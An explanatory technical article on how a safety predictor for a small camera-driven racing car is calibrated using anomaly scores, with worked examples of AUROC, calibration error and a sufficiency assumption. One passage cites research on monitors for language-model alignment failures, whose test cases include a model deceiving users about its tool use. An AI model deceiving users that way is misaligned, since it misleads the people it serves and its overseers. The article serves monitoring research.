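# Why a learned safety predictor can work on anomalies it was never trained on, and how to test whether it does

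## Anomaly scores, safety predictors and unseen anomalies

A safety predictor is a model that estimates, while a system is running, the probability that the system is safe now or will be safe a few steps ahead. The system may be a car that steers by camera, a robot arm, or a language model that answers customers, and its operators can use the estimate to slow the car, halt the arm or hold back the answer. The estimate matters most in conditions that the training data did not contain, such as a dark hall, a worn steering servo or a new kind of trick in a prompt. An anomaly is any condition outside what the system met in normal operation, whether or not it does harm. Recordings without anomalies are called nominal data. Much of the literature calls inputs that differ from the training data out-of-distribution (OOD).

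Cars and robots run in a closed loop, meaning their actions change what they observe next. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, write the loop for a camera-controlled robot in three steps. A controller turns the current image into a command, $u_t = h(y_t)$. The robot's physics turns its state and the command into a new state, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$. The camera turns that state into the next image, $y_{t+1} = o(x_{t+1})$. A fault in one step can therefore affect the others. A steering error doesn't change the current image, but it changes later ones because the car is now somewhere else. A detector that processes stored photographs has no such loop, because its output doesn't affect the next photograph.

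### Making an anomaly score

An anomaly score is a number that rises as an input or a behaviour departs from nominal data. Engineers usually build one without examples of failure, by fitting a model to nominal data and measuring how badly new data fits it. Four ways of building the score recur in work on safety.

*Reconstruction error* comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. If the network has practised only on nominal images, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. For an image $y$ with $n$ pixel values, an encoder $e$ and a decoder $d$, the score is the mean squared difference:

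$$r(y) = \frac{1}{n}\,\lVert y - d(e(y)) \rVert^2$$

*Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a list of features $h$ lies from the nominal average $\mu$, in units of the nominal spread, so that a departure counts for more in a direction where nominal data hardly vary:

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the nominal features, which may be neural network activations or measurements that an engineer chose. For classifiers, a common version drops the square root and uses the distance to the nearest class average, as in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025).

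*Model uncertainty* is the disagreement among several predictions for the same input. In Monte Carlo dropout, the engineer runs one network $S$ times, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and takes the spread of the outputs $f_1, \dots, f_S$ around their mean $\bar f$:

$$u(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\bigl(f_s(x)-\bar f(x)\bigr)^2}$$

A deep ensemble uses several separately trained networks instead of the repeated runs. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) tested both methods as scores updated while a simulated car drove. The ensembles detected most misbehaviours without a false alarm.

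*Perplexity* applies to text. A language model assigns a probability $q$ to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the ones before it, and perplexity turns the average surprise over $T$ tokens into a single number:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Bigr)$$

A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens at every step. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) applies perplexity to computer logs because a language model that has learned normal log entries should predict the traces of an attack less well.

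Each of these scores depends on an assumption about how a model behaves on data unlike its training data, and that assumption can fail. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, warn that autoencoders sometimes reconstruct anomalies well. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, explain one way this happens. Training forces the network to reconstruct nominal images but doesn't limit what else it can reconstruct. In their experiment, the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7 are nominal. The network cannot reproduce an 8, so the error is large. But a 1 can fall within the space that the three nominal digits jointly span, in which case its error is small and it passes as nominal.

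### From scores to a probability

A raw score says nothing definite about danger. A two-stage predictor therefore adds a small learned function that takes one or more scores and returns a probability of safety. The simplest choice is a logistic curve,

$$p(\text{safe}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-br)}}$$

with two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to fit from moments whose outcome is known. With $a=3$ and $b=5$, a score of 0 gives a probability of 0.95, a score of 0.6 gives 0.5 and a score of 1 gives 0.12. A variant keeps an existing predictor and places a calibrator behind it, a small function that adjusts the stated confidence as the scores rise. The racing-car system of Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, is of this kind.

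Related designs do not output a probability. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) describes FAIL-Detect, a method for robots that first learns scalar signals that correlate with failure and then sets alarm thresholds for them. The thresholds vary over time and come from conformal prediction, a statistical procedure that sets limits from held-out data. FAIL-Detect needs no recordings of failure. Training a second stage that maps scores to probabilities usually does require anomalies, even when the scores themselves do not depend on them. High scores are rare in nominal data, so nominal data alone provides little evidence of how risk changes when the score is high.

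The alternative is a single classifier that takes the raw input and outputs the risk. *ReAP* (2026), a study of failure monitors for robots, includes baseline classifiers trained directly on successful and failed runs. Earlier predictors by Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin also worked from images. Their "monolithic" version estimated safety directly from past images, while their "composite" version first forecast future images and then evaluated those.

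A classifier that takes the full image as input can exploit anything that separates failures from successes in training, including coincidental patterns in the sample. *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) demonstrates this with coloured digits. Red digits, and the digit one in any colour, counted as normal. A classifier whose only training anomalies were blue learned to treat blue as the mark of an anomaly. It scored 75 out of 100 for detection across all the true anomalies, against 98 for a method that used no labelled anomalies, and it failed on anomalies such as a cyan five or a yellow eight. A function whose only input is a reconstruction error cannot learn to treat blue as a sign of an anomaly. However, it has to give two faults with the same score the same probability of failure, even if their consequences are very different.

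### Detection, ranking and calibration

The claim that a predictor "works" on new anomalies can mean three separate things. Detection means the score is higher on anomalous inputs than on nominal ones. Ranking means the predictor gives dangerous moments a higher risk than safe ones. Calibration means the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 80 in 100 moments with a predicted safety of 0.8 turn out safe. Mao and colleagues report the three in separate tables, as more papers should.

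The usual measure for both detection and ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a predictor assigns risks of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 to three dangerous moments, and 0.5 and 0.1 to two safe ones. The dangerous moment scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. For detection, the positives are anomalous inputs and the negatives are nominal ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then used Mahalanobis distance on its features to detect pictures of dogs. The AUROC was only 0.537, close to guessing, because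 training had not required the network to learn the features that separate dogs from cats, and so its features for the two were similar.

For calibration the standard measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into bins by stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability $\bar p_b$ and the observed share of safe outcomes $\bar y_b$, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of cases $n_b$ in its bin:

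$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar y_b - \bar p_b \rvert$$

Suppose the predictor assigns a 0.9 probability of safety to 60 of 100 moments, and 48 of those (80%) turn out safe. It assigns 0.6 to the other 40, and 16 of those (40%) turn out safe. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.14. The result depends somewhat on the binning, as *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out. Mao and colleagues use 15 equal-width bins.

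The same 100 moments show that ranking and calibration can each change without the other. The predictor's AUROC is 0.71. Changing its two outputs from 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.8 and 0.4 reduces the ECE to zero but leaves the AUROC at 0.71, because the order of the moments stays the same. Changing both outputs to 0.64, the overall share of safe moments, also gives an ECE of zero, but the AUROC falls to 0.5 because the predictor no longer distinguishes between moments. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) also warns that a forecaster that always predicts the base rate is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling cases apart.

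### What a monitor watches

Detecting an anomaly is also different from judging whether it is dangerous. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, distinguish the question "is this safe?" from "is this something I've seen before?" Engineers who build runtime monitors, which check a system during operation, have long mixed the two questions. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, classify these monitors by what they monitor.

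A monitor of the operational design domain (ODD) checks whether the system is operating in the conditions it was designed for. For a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, it checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude lie within a fixed approach cone. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor, in the stricter sense used here, compares the input with the training data and ignores the model. One such monitor flags any image with extreme brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges. An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor looks for signs of error inside the model or in its output. The idea goes back to *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022), which defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct. This set can include inputs unlike the training data and leave out inputs similar to it.

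Under this scheme, the reconstruction error of a separate autoencoder belongs to OOD monitoring. Dropout uncertainty and Mahalanobis distance on the monitored model's own activations belong to OMS monitoring, although most papers call them OOD detectors. Dario and colleagues draw this stricter border because, when an internal feature looks odd, nobody can tell whether the input was strange or the model misread an ordinary one. The border is not settled. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) attributes to the European aviation regulator a division into input, output and internal representation of the situation. The paper also reserves "out of model scope" for inputs that fail to activate the internal features on which the prediction relies.

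In the runway experiment, how unusual an image looked was not a reliable guide to whether the network would get it wrong. The network made an error on about 20% of 2,212 ordinary test images. Each monitor alone caught errors on between 4.0% and 4.6% of the images. All three together caught errors on 9.7%, but they also rejected a further 31% of the images, on which the network had been right. Dario and colleagues then corrupted the images. Under mild Gaussian noise, the OOD monitor rejected almost every image, although the network was still right on 68% of them. Under a medium "frosted" blur, the network was wrong on 39% of the images, but the monitor rejected only 19%. From their figures, it rejected about 22% of the blurred images that the network had read correctly and only 16% of those it had misread. A safety predictor that relied on this monitor would have overestimated the danger from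 the noise and underestimated the danger from the blur.

### Grades of "unseen"

"Unseen" can also mean several things. In its weakest sense, the test contains a new recording of a fault that was in the training data. Even this test needs a careful split, because consecutive video frames are nearly identical and splitting them at random puts near-copies of the test images into training. Mao and colleagues split by whole drives for that reason, and Dario and colleagues split by runway.

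A new severity is a harder case because the function must extrapolate to a stronger or weaker version of a familiar fault. In the runway data, the network's error rate rose from 32% to 60% to 82% across three strengths of Gaussian noise, and a curve fitted only to the mild end would have to extrapolate to the rest. A new type is a different specific fault, such as frost on the lens after training on fog. A new family is a fault from outside the group of types that share a cause or an effect, such as a steering fault after training only on degraded images.

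Whether an anomaly counts as a new type or a new family depends on who classifies it. Feng and colleagues withheld several kinds of language-model misbehaviour from training, two of which involved deceiving the user about the use of software tools. When they added one of these two to the training data, detection of the other improved. The two had separate test sets but hardly belonged to different families. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, also distinguish inputs that look different, such as a blurred road sign, from inputs that mean something different, such as a kind of sign the car has never encountered. They note that a vehicle may need to respond differently to each.

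### Why success is puzzling

Earlier research gives little reason to expect a predictor to succeed at the harder grades. Hodge and colleagues observe that models may do well on familiar kinds of OOD data and poorly on new ones. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2021) found that adding labelled anomalies to the training data can make a detector much worse at finding different ones, particularly when the labelled anomalies resemble normal data. In its *New preprint* announcement of the racing-car predictor, the University of Florida was candid about its surprise: "Somehow, it manages to generalize to unseen anomalies in sensing and dynamics."

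Suppose an engineer fits the logistic curve from earlier on foggy drives, and it returns 0.5 at a score of 0.6 because half of the foggy moments with that score ended off the track. If the car then develops a steering delay and the score again reads 0.6, the curve still returns 0.5. The engineer can't tell from the fog data whether half of these new moments will also end off the track, or nearly all, or nearly none. The prediction is right if equal scores happen to carry equal risk under both faults, a condition called sufficiency. It can also look right when the condition fails, if the test is too weak to detect the error.

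## A racing car tested on four faults it was not trained for

The car is a DonkeyCar, a small vehicle that steers itself around a track using a camera. The study is part of a project that the US National Science Foundation has funded since July 2025. In *CPS*, the grant's public abstract, Ruchkin writes that little connects the severity of an anomaly to actual safety violations "beyond vague statistical correlation". The project aims to strengthen this connection by scoring anomalies separately in perception, dynamics and control, and computing a safety confidence from those scores.

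Mao and colleagues carry out part of this plan. They run a model of normal driving alongside a finished safety predictor and turn the driving model's errors into the two anomaly scores that their calibrator takes as input.

### A predictor and a world model, both frozen

The safety predictor is a convolutional network with 2.6 million parameters. It takes a single colour image of 64 × 64 pixels and returns the probability that the car will be safe $k$ frames later, where $k$ is 1, 5, 10 and so on up to 50. An output of 0.5 or more counts as "safe". One image doesn't show how fast the car is moving or what the controller will do next. But the controller is fixed and tends to react to a given position in the same way, so the predictor can learn what usually happens next.

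The world model is a network that predicts how a scene will develop. An autoencoder compresses each image from 12,288 numbers to 1,024. A recurrent network, which carries information forward from frame to frame, then predicts the next compressed image from the previous ones and the steering and throttle commands. World models are often used to train controllers on simulated experience, but Mao and colleagues use only the model's prediction errors. They trained the safety predictor and the world model on nominal drives, then froze the weights of both so that later faults could not change them.

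### Two scores between 0 and 1

The perception score, $\rho$, comes from the autoencoder's reconstruction error. The program averages the error over the last 100 frames to get a raw value $r$, then rescales it with the mean $\mu_\rho$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_\rho$ of the same quantity on held-out nominal drives:

$$\rho = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{r-\mu_\rho}{2\,\sigma_\rho}\right)$$

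"Clip" means that results below 0 become 0 and results above 1 become 1. If the nominal mean is 0.010 and the standard deviation is 0.002, a raw error of 0.012 gives a score of 0.5. Errors of 0.014 and 0.050 both give 1, so the score does not separate a bad fault from a much worse one. The long average suppresses flicker, for example from the camera's automatic exposure. But at 10 to 30 frames a second it covers three to ten seconds of driving, and a mild fault needs part of that time to raise the score.

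The dynamics score, $\delta$, starts from 12 measurements of how the car is behaving. Three of them describe the uncertainty of the recurrent network. The program repeats its forecast 20 times with dropout switched on and records the average, the peak and the variability of the disagreement. Six describe the steering commands over the last 100 frames:

- the longest stretch of constant steering
- the longest such stretch during a turn
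- the share of turning frames in which the steering stays constant
- how often the steering reverses direction
- how jerky it is
- its average value

Two more measure how strongly changes in steering correlate with changes in the compressed image, and how many frames later that correlation peaks. A processing delay, for instance, should make the peak come later. The last is the share of rapid jitter in the steering signal.

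The program then computes the Mahalanobis distance between these 12 numbers and their nominal average, and rescales and clips this distance the same way as the reconstruction error. Neither score uses any record of whether the car was safe.

### From the scores to a temperature

Before calibration, the program runs the safety predictor nine times for each moment, once on the original image and eight times on copies with random changes in contrast and saturation and a little added noise. It averages the nine outputs into one probability, $\bar p$. This is called test-time augmentation. If the predictor relies on small details of appearance, its outputs will differ across the copies and the average will usually be closer to 0.5.

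The calibrator then applies a temperature, a number that divides the predictor's log-odds. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) introduced this use of temperature to correct the overconfidence of modern image classifiers. One temperature per classifier was often enough. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, it cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. But Guo and colleagues assumed that the test images came from the same distribution as the images used to fit the temperature. A fixed temperature divides the log-odds by the same number even when the lighting changes.

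Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, replaced the fixed number with one that depends on the input. Their method, density-aware calibration or DAC, measures how far an image's internal features lie from their nearest neighbours in the training data and raises the temperature as the distance grows. They kept the weights on these distances positive, because a negative weight would give outliers high confidence. The car's calibrator has the same structure, with the two anomaly scores in place of the distances:

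$$T = T_k \,\exp(w_\rho\,\rho + w_\delta\,\delta)$$

$$\tilde p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}, \qquad z = \ln\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}$$

Here $T_k$ is a base temperature for predictions $k$ frames ahead, $z$ is the log-odds of the averaged prediction, and $\tilde p$ is the calibrated probability of safety. The weights $w_\rho$ and $w_\delta$ set how strongly each score affects $\tilde p$. Mao and colleagues first fit the base temperatures on nominal drives, then the two weights on a mixture of nominal and artificially perturbed drives. Each of the 11 horizons has its own base temperature, but all share the same two weights, so the calibrator has 13 fitted numbers and little room to overfit to particular drives. The weights cannot be negative, so a higher anomaly score can never make a prediction more confident.

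Mao and colleagues do not report the fitted values, so the numbers in this example are illustrative. $T_k$ is 1.5, $w_\rho$ is 1, and the dynamics score is 0. The predictor returns a 0.95 probability of safety, so the log-odds are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94.

On a nominal image with $\rho = 0$, the temperature stays at 1.5. The log-odds become 2.94/1.5 = 1.96, and the calibrated probability is 0.88. If the image is so unfamiliar that $\rho = 1$, the temperature rises to 1.5 × 2.72 = 4.08. The log-odds fall to 0.72 and the probability to 0.67. The same settings give these results for other predictions:

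| Averaged prediction | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.33 |

### Why the verdict stays the same

In every column of the table, the predictions stay on the side of 0.5 where they started. This is because log-odds are positive for probabilities above 0.5 and negative for those below it, and dividing them by a positive temperature changes their size but not their sign. As the temperature grows without limit, each probability approaches 0.5 but doesn't cross it.

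Other simple calibrators can change the verdict. Platt scaling, one of the methods Mao and colleagues use for comparison, multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another. If it multiplies the log-odds of a 0.60 prediction by 1 and adds −1, the prediction becomes 0.36 and the verdict changes from safe to unsafe. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that temperature scaling is the only calibrator that multiplies and adds in this way without ever changing a classifier's verdict. Engineers usually count this as an advantage because calibration then cannot lower the classifier's accuracy.

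The same property also limits what calibration can do for a safety predictor under a fault. Suppose the predictor returns 0.95 for 100 frames in a dark hall, and the car turns out to be safe in only 30 of them. The correct probability is 0.30. However high the temperature, the calibrated value stays above 0.5, so it is at least 0.2 too high and all 100 frames still count as safe. The calibrator can learn when to lower the confidence, but it can't correct a wrong classification.

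The calibrator also reduces confidence in warnings. In the example, a predicted safety probability of 0.05 becomes 0.12 at $\rho = 0$ and 0.33 at $\rho = 1$, when the image is very unfamiliar. An operator who stops the car whenever the probability falls below 0.2 would therefore stop it at $\rho = 0$ but let it continue at $\rho = 1$. If the prediction is 0.95 and the operator slows the car whenever the probability falls below 0.8, the car keeps its speed at $\rho = 0$ and slows down at $\rho = 1$. Whether the calibrator makes the car more cautious thus depends on where the operator sets the threshold.

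Because the temperature depends on $\rho$, scaling can change the order of two predictions, but only if both are on the same side of 0.5. For example, a prediction of 0.95 at $\rho = 1$ becomes 0.67, while a prediction of 0.80 at $\rho = 0$ becomes 0.72. A single temperature for all inputs would preserve the order.

The averaging step before the calibrator has no such guarantee. If the original image gives 0.55 and the eight altered copies average 0.45, the overall mean is 0.46 and the verdict changes to unsafe. Averaging can also make a correct verdict wrong. Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, found that averaging predictions over altered copies of small medical images lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations of network and dataset. In the worst case, on images of tissue samples, accuracy fell from 87% to 55%. The car's version is milder because it keeps the original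 image among the nine and changes only colour and noise. Medeiros also flipped, rotated and cropped the images, and found those changes more harmful than changes of intensity. Still, only this averaging can correct a wrong verdict in the car's pipeline, and it does not use the anomaly scores.

### The drives, the faults and the labels

Mao and colleagues split the 25 recorded nominal drives into 17 for training, four for calibration and four for testing. The base temperatures and the nominal averages in both scores therefore come from four drives.

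To fit the two weights, the calibrator also needs examples with high anomaly scores. Mao and colleagues made these by editing recordings, so the changes could not affect where the car went. Eight kinds of visual perturbation came from ImageNet-C, a standard collection of image corruptions. Three more altered the relation between images and commands, through a mismatch in speed, commands from a different drive, or an offset of the commands within the same drive. They left out the types they judged to overlap with the tests, including changes of brightness and contrast, blur, frozen frames and delayed commands. The later discussion of leakage covers how well this separates training from testing.

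The test faults, in contrast, acted while the car was driving on the physical track:

- Darkness: seven drives, 4,858 frames
- Blur: eight drives, 4,703 frames
- Actuation bias, which shifts the steering: 17 drives, 10,117 frames
- Latency, a delay in processing: five drives, 2,575 frames

Together they make up 37 drives and 22,253 frames. None of these drives was used to train the world model, the safety predictor or the calibrator.

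An overhead camera supplied the safety labels by tracking a coloured marker on the car. Software then computed the cross-track error, which is the car's distance from its intended line, and a frame counted as unsafe if this distance exceeded a fixed limit. The camera is not part of the deployed system. Labelling frames automatically avoids much manual work. For an earlier predictor, Mao and colleagues defined safety as staying in the right-hand lane and labelled more than 10,000 images by hand, which took five to ten hours.

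Only 52.5% of the nominal frames are safe by the distance rule, so "nominal" does not mean "safe" in these data. The share is higher in the dark drives (63.4%) and the blurred drives (70.7%), and lower with steering bias (47.6%) and latency (42.6%). In this sample, the two visual faults were not associated with worse driving overall. A calibrator that lowered the probability of safety whenever an image looked strange would have moved the prediction in the wrong direction on many of these frames. One that moves predictions towards 0.5 assumes only that predictions on unfamiliar images deserve less confidence, not that those images mean danger.

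### What the calibrator achieved

The faults made the frozen predictor much worse at telling safe moments from dangerous ones. Its AUROC, averaged over the horizons, fell from 0.944 on nominal drives to between 0.676 and 0.774 under the four faults. The drop was largest for predictions further ahead. In darkness, the AUROC was 0.834 for predictions five frames ahead but only 0.547 for predictions 50 frames ahead, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. On nominal drives, it was still 0.897 at 50 frames ahead.

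The predictor's confidence barely reflected this decline. When Mao and colleagues used low confidence as an anomaly score, its AUROC for telling each fault from nominal driving was between 0.534 and 0.557. Their own combined anomaly score averaged 0.830 on the same task. An ordinary calibrator has trouble here because it receives only the stated probability, so it treats a 0.95 from a dark drive the same as a 0.95 from a nominal one.

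The main result is the calibration error. For each fault, Mao and colleagues average the ECE over horizons from five to 50 frames, and then average the four faults with equal weight:

| Fault | AUROC of the frozen predictor | ECE, uncalibrated | ECE, fixed temperature per horizon | ECE, density-aware calibration | ECE, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 0.676 | 0.365 | 0.305 | 0.266 | 0.165 |
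| Blur | 0.774 | 0.221 | 0.166 | 0.136 | 0.098 |
| Steering bias | 0.763 | 0.251 | 0.194 | 0.152 | 0.076 |
| Latency | 0.756 | 0.259 | 0.206 | 0.181 | 0.127 |
| Mean | 0.742 | 0.274 | 0.218 | 0.184 | 0.116 |

The full method reduces the mean error from 0.274 to 0.116, which is 37% lower than the error of density-aware calibration, the best of the five baselines. It has the lowest error under all four faults, so its better average is not due to a single easy fault. Three standard methods (Platt scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning) did no better on average than the fixed temperature.

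Some of the advantage of Mao and colleagues' full method over the best baseline may come from how they set up that baseline. The original method of Tomani and colleagues combines distances from several layers of the network and fits a weight for each. The car study's version uses one layer and a fixed formula, $T = T_k \exp(2d)$, where $d$ is the rescaled distance. Mao and colleagues' full method could adjust its weights to the perturbed drives, and it also averaged over augmented images. A baseline with a fitted factor in place of the 2 and the same averaging would be a closer comparison.

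The largest proportional gain over that baseline came under steering bias, where the error halved from 0.152 to 0.076. Tests with individual parts removed showed that nearly all of the gain from the two scores comes from the perception score rather than the dynamics score.

On the nominal test drives, the full method had a mean ECE of 0.121, slightly higher than its mean under the faults. Mao and colleagues present this figure as evidence that the calibrator preserves performance when nothing is wrong, but it is not small. Darkness remained the hardest case, with an error of 0.165 after calibration.

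Mao and colleagues repeated the analysis with five random splits of the nominal calibration data. The full method's mean error had a standard deviation of only 0.003 across the splits, and its improvements over the fixed temperature and density-aware calibration were statistically significant. Every repetition used the same 37 test drives, only five of which had the latency fault. The repetitions show that the result does not depend on a lucky choice of calibration data, but they do not measure how much it would vary on new drives.

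### Cost and limits

The calibration formula takes less than a hundredth of a millisecond to compute. Almost all of the added time comes from computing the anomaly scores. Starting from a full window of 100 frames, one prediction takes 525 milliseconds, compared with 180 for the world model and the predictor with a fixed temperature. About 80% of the increase comes from the repeated forecasts with dropout, which are needed only for the dynamics score. For live use, Mao and colleagues propose running the predictor and its nine images on every frame, which takes about 15 milliseconds, and updating the anomaly scores separately about every ten frames. The calibrator would then use the latest scores.

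The researchers acknowledge that cross-track error is a geometric stand-in for danger and does not record collisions, although they describe it as the standard measure for small racing cars and closely related to leaving the track. They also note that the transfer from artificial perturbations to real faults depends on approximate sufficiency, meaning that situations with equal scores carry roughly equal risk. They regard their results as indirect support for this assumption, not verification of it. Finally, they warn that the calibrator may not extrapolate to faults more severe than those in its training data. Because the scores are clipped at 1, the temperature reaches its maximum once both scores do, and a worsening fault cannot reduce the confidence any further.

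The study did not test whether better confidence makes the car drive more safely. No part of the system slowed or stopped the car in response to the calibrated probability, and Mao and colleagues leave that step to future work, along with updating the calibrator during operation. The new method also does not yet have the formal guarantees promised in the grant. For the earlier predictor, Mao and colleagues computed statistical bounds on the calibration error, which averaged 0.063 for the donkey car. Those bounds assume that new data come from the same distribution as the calibration data, and a fault absent from the calibration data breaks that assumption.

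## When equal anomaly scores mean equal risk

A fault that produces unfamiliar camera images can still give the car's calibrator familiar inputs. An image from the camera contains 12,288 numbers, and a dark hall changes nearly all of them. The calibrator receives only three numbers for each moment, all between 0 and 1: the averaged prediction and the two anomaly scores. Suppose a dark hall produces a prediction of 0.9, a perception score of 0.7 and a dynamics score of 0.1, and frosted images in the training data often produced similar values. The calibrator can then apply what it learned from the frosted images about a perception score of 0.7, without having to extrapolate from frost to darkness.

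This is the most plausible way for the transfer to be real. The new fault's scores must fall within the range that training covered, which is easy to arrange with a few coarse scores. They must also correspond to the same risk as they did in training, which the calibrator's designer cannot arrange because it depends on the faults themselves.

### The assumption in symbols

Mao and colleagues put both the behaviour of the scores and their link to risk into a single assumption. Let $c$ be a type of corruption, either an edit to a recording or a real fault, and let $s$ be its severity. Monotonicity means that a worse version of the same fault never has a lower score:

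$$s_1 \le s_2 \;\Rightarrow\; \rho(c,s_1) \le \rho(c,s_2) \;\text{ and }\; \delta(c,s_1) \le \delta(c,s_2)$$

Approximate sufficiency means that the type of fault adds almost nothing once the prediction $\hat p$ and the scores are known:

$$\Pr(\text{safe} \mid \hat p, \rho, \delta, c) \approx \Pr(\text{safe} \mid \hat p, \rho, \delta)$$

Among moments with the same prediction and the same two scores, about the same share should turn out safe whether the anomaly comes from frost, darkness or a steering fault.

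Monotonicity is a weak condition that even a constant score would satisfy. It applies to different strengths of the same fault and doesn't make scores comparable between faults, so the transfer depends on sufficiency.

Sufficiency compares only moments with the same prediction, so it can hold even though the car was safe more often in the blurred drives than in the latency drives. The predictor may have returned lower probabilities in the latency drives, in which case moments with equal predictions could still be equally safe. But for sufficiency to hold, the distribution of predictions and scores must differ between the two faults, because identical distributions would require equal shares of safe frames.

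The assumption sets no tolerance for "approximately", but the tolerance limits how large the calibration error on a new fault can be. Suppose the calibrator returns the correct share for the training faults, and the share under a new fault never differs from it by more than 0.05. With enough data, the calibration error on the new fault cannot exceed 0.05, but it could reach 0.4 if the shares could differ by that much.

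Mao and colleagues call their assumption a sufficient condition for the calibrator to generalise, and they do not claim to verify it exactly. Strictly, the calibrator must also be able to produce the right answer, and the temperature formula cannot do this when the prediction is on the wrong side of 0.5, even if the assumption holds perfectly.

### What the calibrator's limits contribute and cost

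Clipping the anomaly score at 1 limits how much an extreme fault can change the prediction. In the earlier example, a reconstruction error of 0.050 would give a score of 10 without clipping. With the same illustrative settings, the temperature would then be about 33,000, and a prediction of 0.95 would become 0.50 instead of 0.67. As long as some training examples reach a score of 1, no later fault can score above the range the calibrator was fitted on.

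The non-negative weights prevent a higher anomaly score from raising the calibrator's confidence. In a small set of perturbed recordings, the predictor might by chance do better on strange images than on ordinary ones. An unconstrained fit would then learn to raise confidence whenever an image looked strange, including in a dark hall. With the constraint, the weight can fall no lower than zero, at which point the calibrator ignores the score.

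The calibrator has only two weights for 11 kinds of perturbation, so it cannot memorise them by learning one response to frost and another to pixelation. It can only fit an average relation between the scores and the predictor's reliability. That relation might also hold for a new fault, unlike a response specific to frost.

Clipping removes information about severity that the calibrator could use. The perception score reaches 1 at only two standard deviations above the nominal mean, a level that about 2% of ordinary driving would also reach if the nominal values followed a normal distribution. On the runway images of Dario and colleagues, stronger noise caused many more errors. If a score had already reached its maximum at the weakest noise, a calibrator fitted there would greatly underestimate the error rate at the strongest. Clipping therefore brings severe faults into the familiar range,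 but only by giving them the same score as milder faults that may carry less risk.

### Calibration in every environment

*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) studies a closely related condition for classifiers used in new environments, such as hospitals that supplied no training data. In one example, a classifier assigns some patients a 0.9 probability of illness, but 85% of these patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. If both hospitals have the same number of such patients, the classifier looks calibrated on the combined records but is wrong in each hospital. This suggests that it relies on a feature whose link to illness varies between hospitals, such as the marks that technicians put on X-rays. Wald and colleagues call such a link a spurious correlation.

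Let $f(X)$ be the classifier's output, $Y$ the true label (0 or 1) and $E$ the environment. The classifier is calibrated in every environment if, for every output $\alpha$ and every environment $e$ in which that output occurs,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)=\alpha,\, E=e] = \alpha$$

A classifier is invariant if the probability of a positive label, given an output of $\alpha$, is the same in all environments, even if it doesn't equal $\alpha$. The label is then independent of the environment once the output is known. Wald and colleagues prove that a classifier calibrated in every environment is invariant. They also prove that, for any invariant classifier, a function $g$ can turn its output into a probability that is calibrated in every environment, without increasing the mean squared error in any of them.

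The car's sufficiency condition has the same form, with anomaly type in place of hospital, safety in place of illness, and the prediction and two scores together in place of the single output. Here $g$ is the ideal calibrator, which returns the share of safe moments for each combination of the three numbers. A single function of these numbers can return the correct share for every fault at every combination if and only if sufficiency holds exactly.

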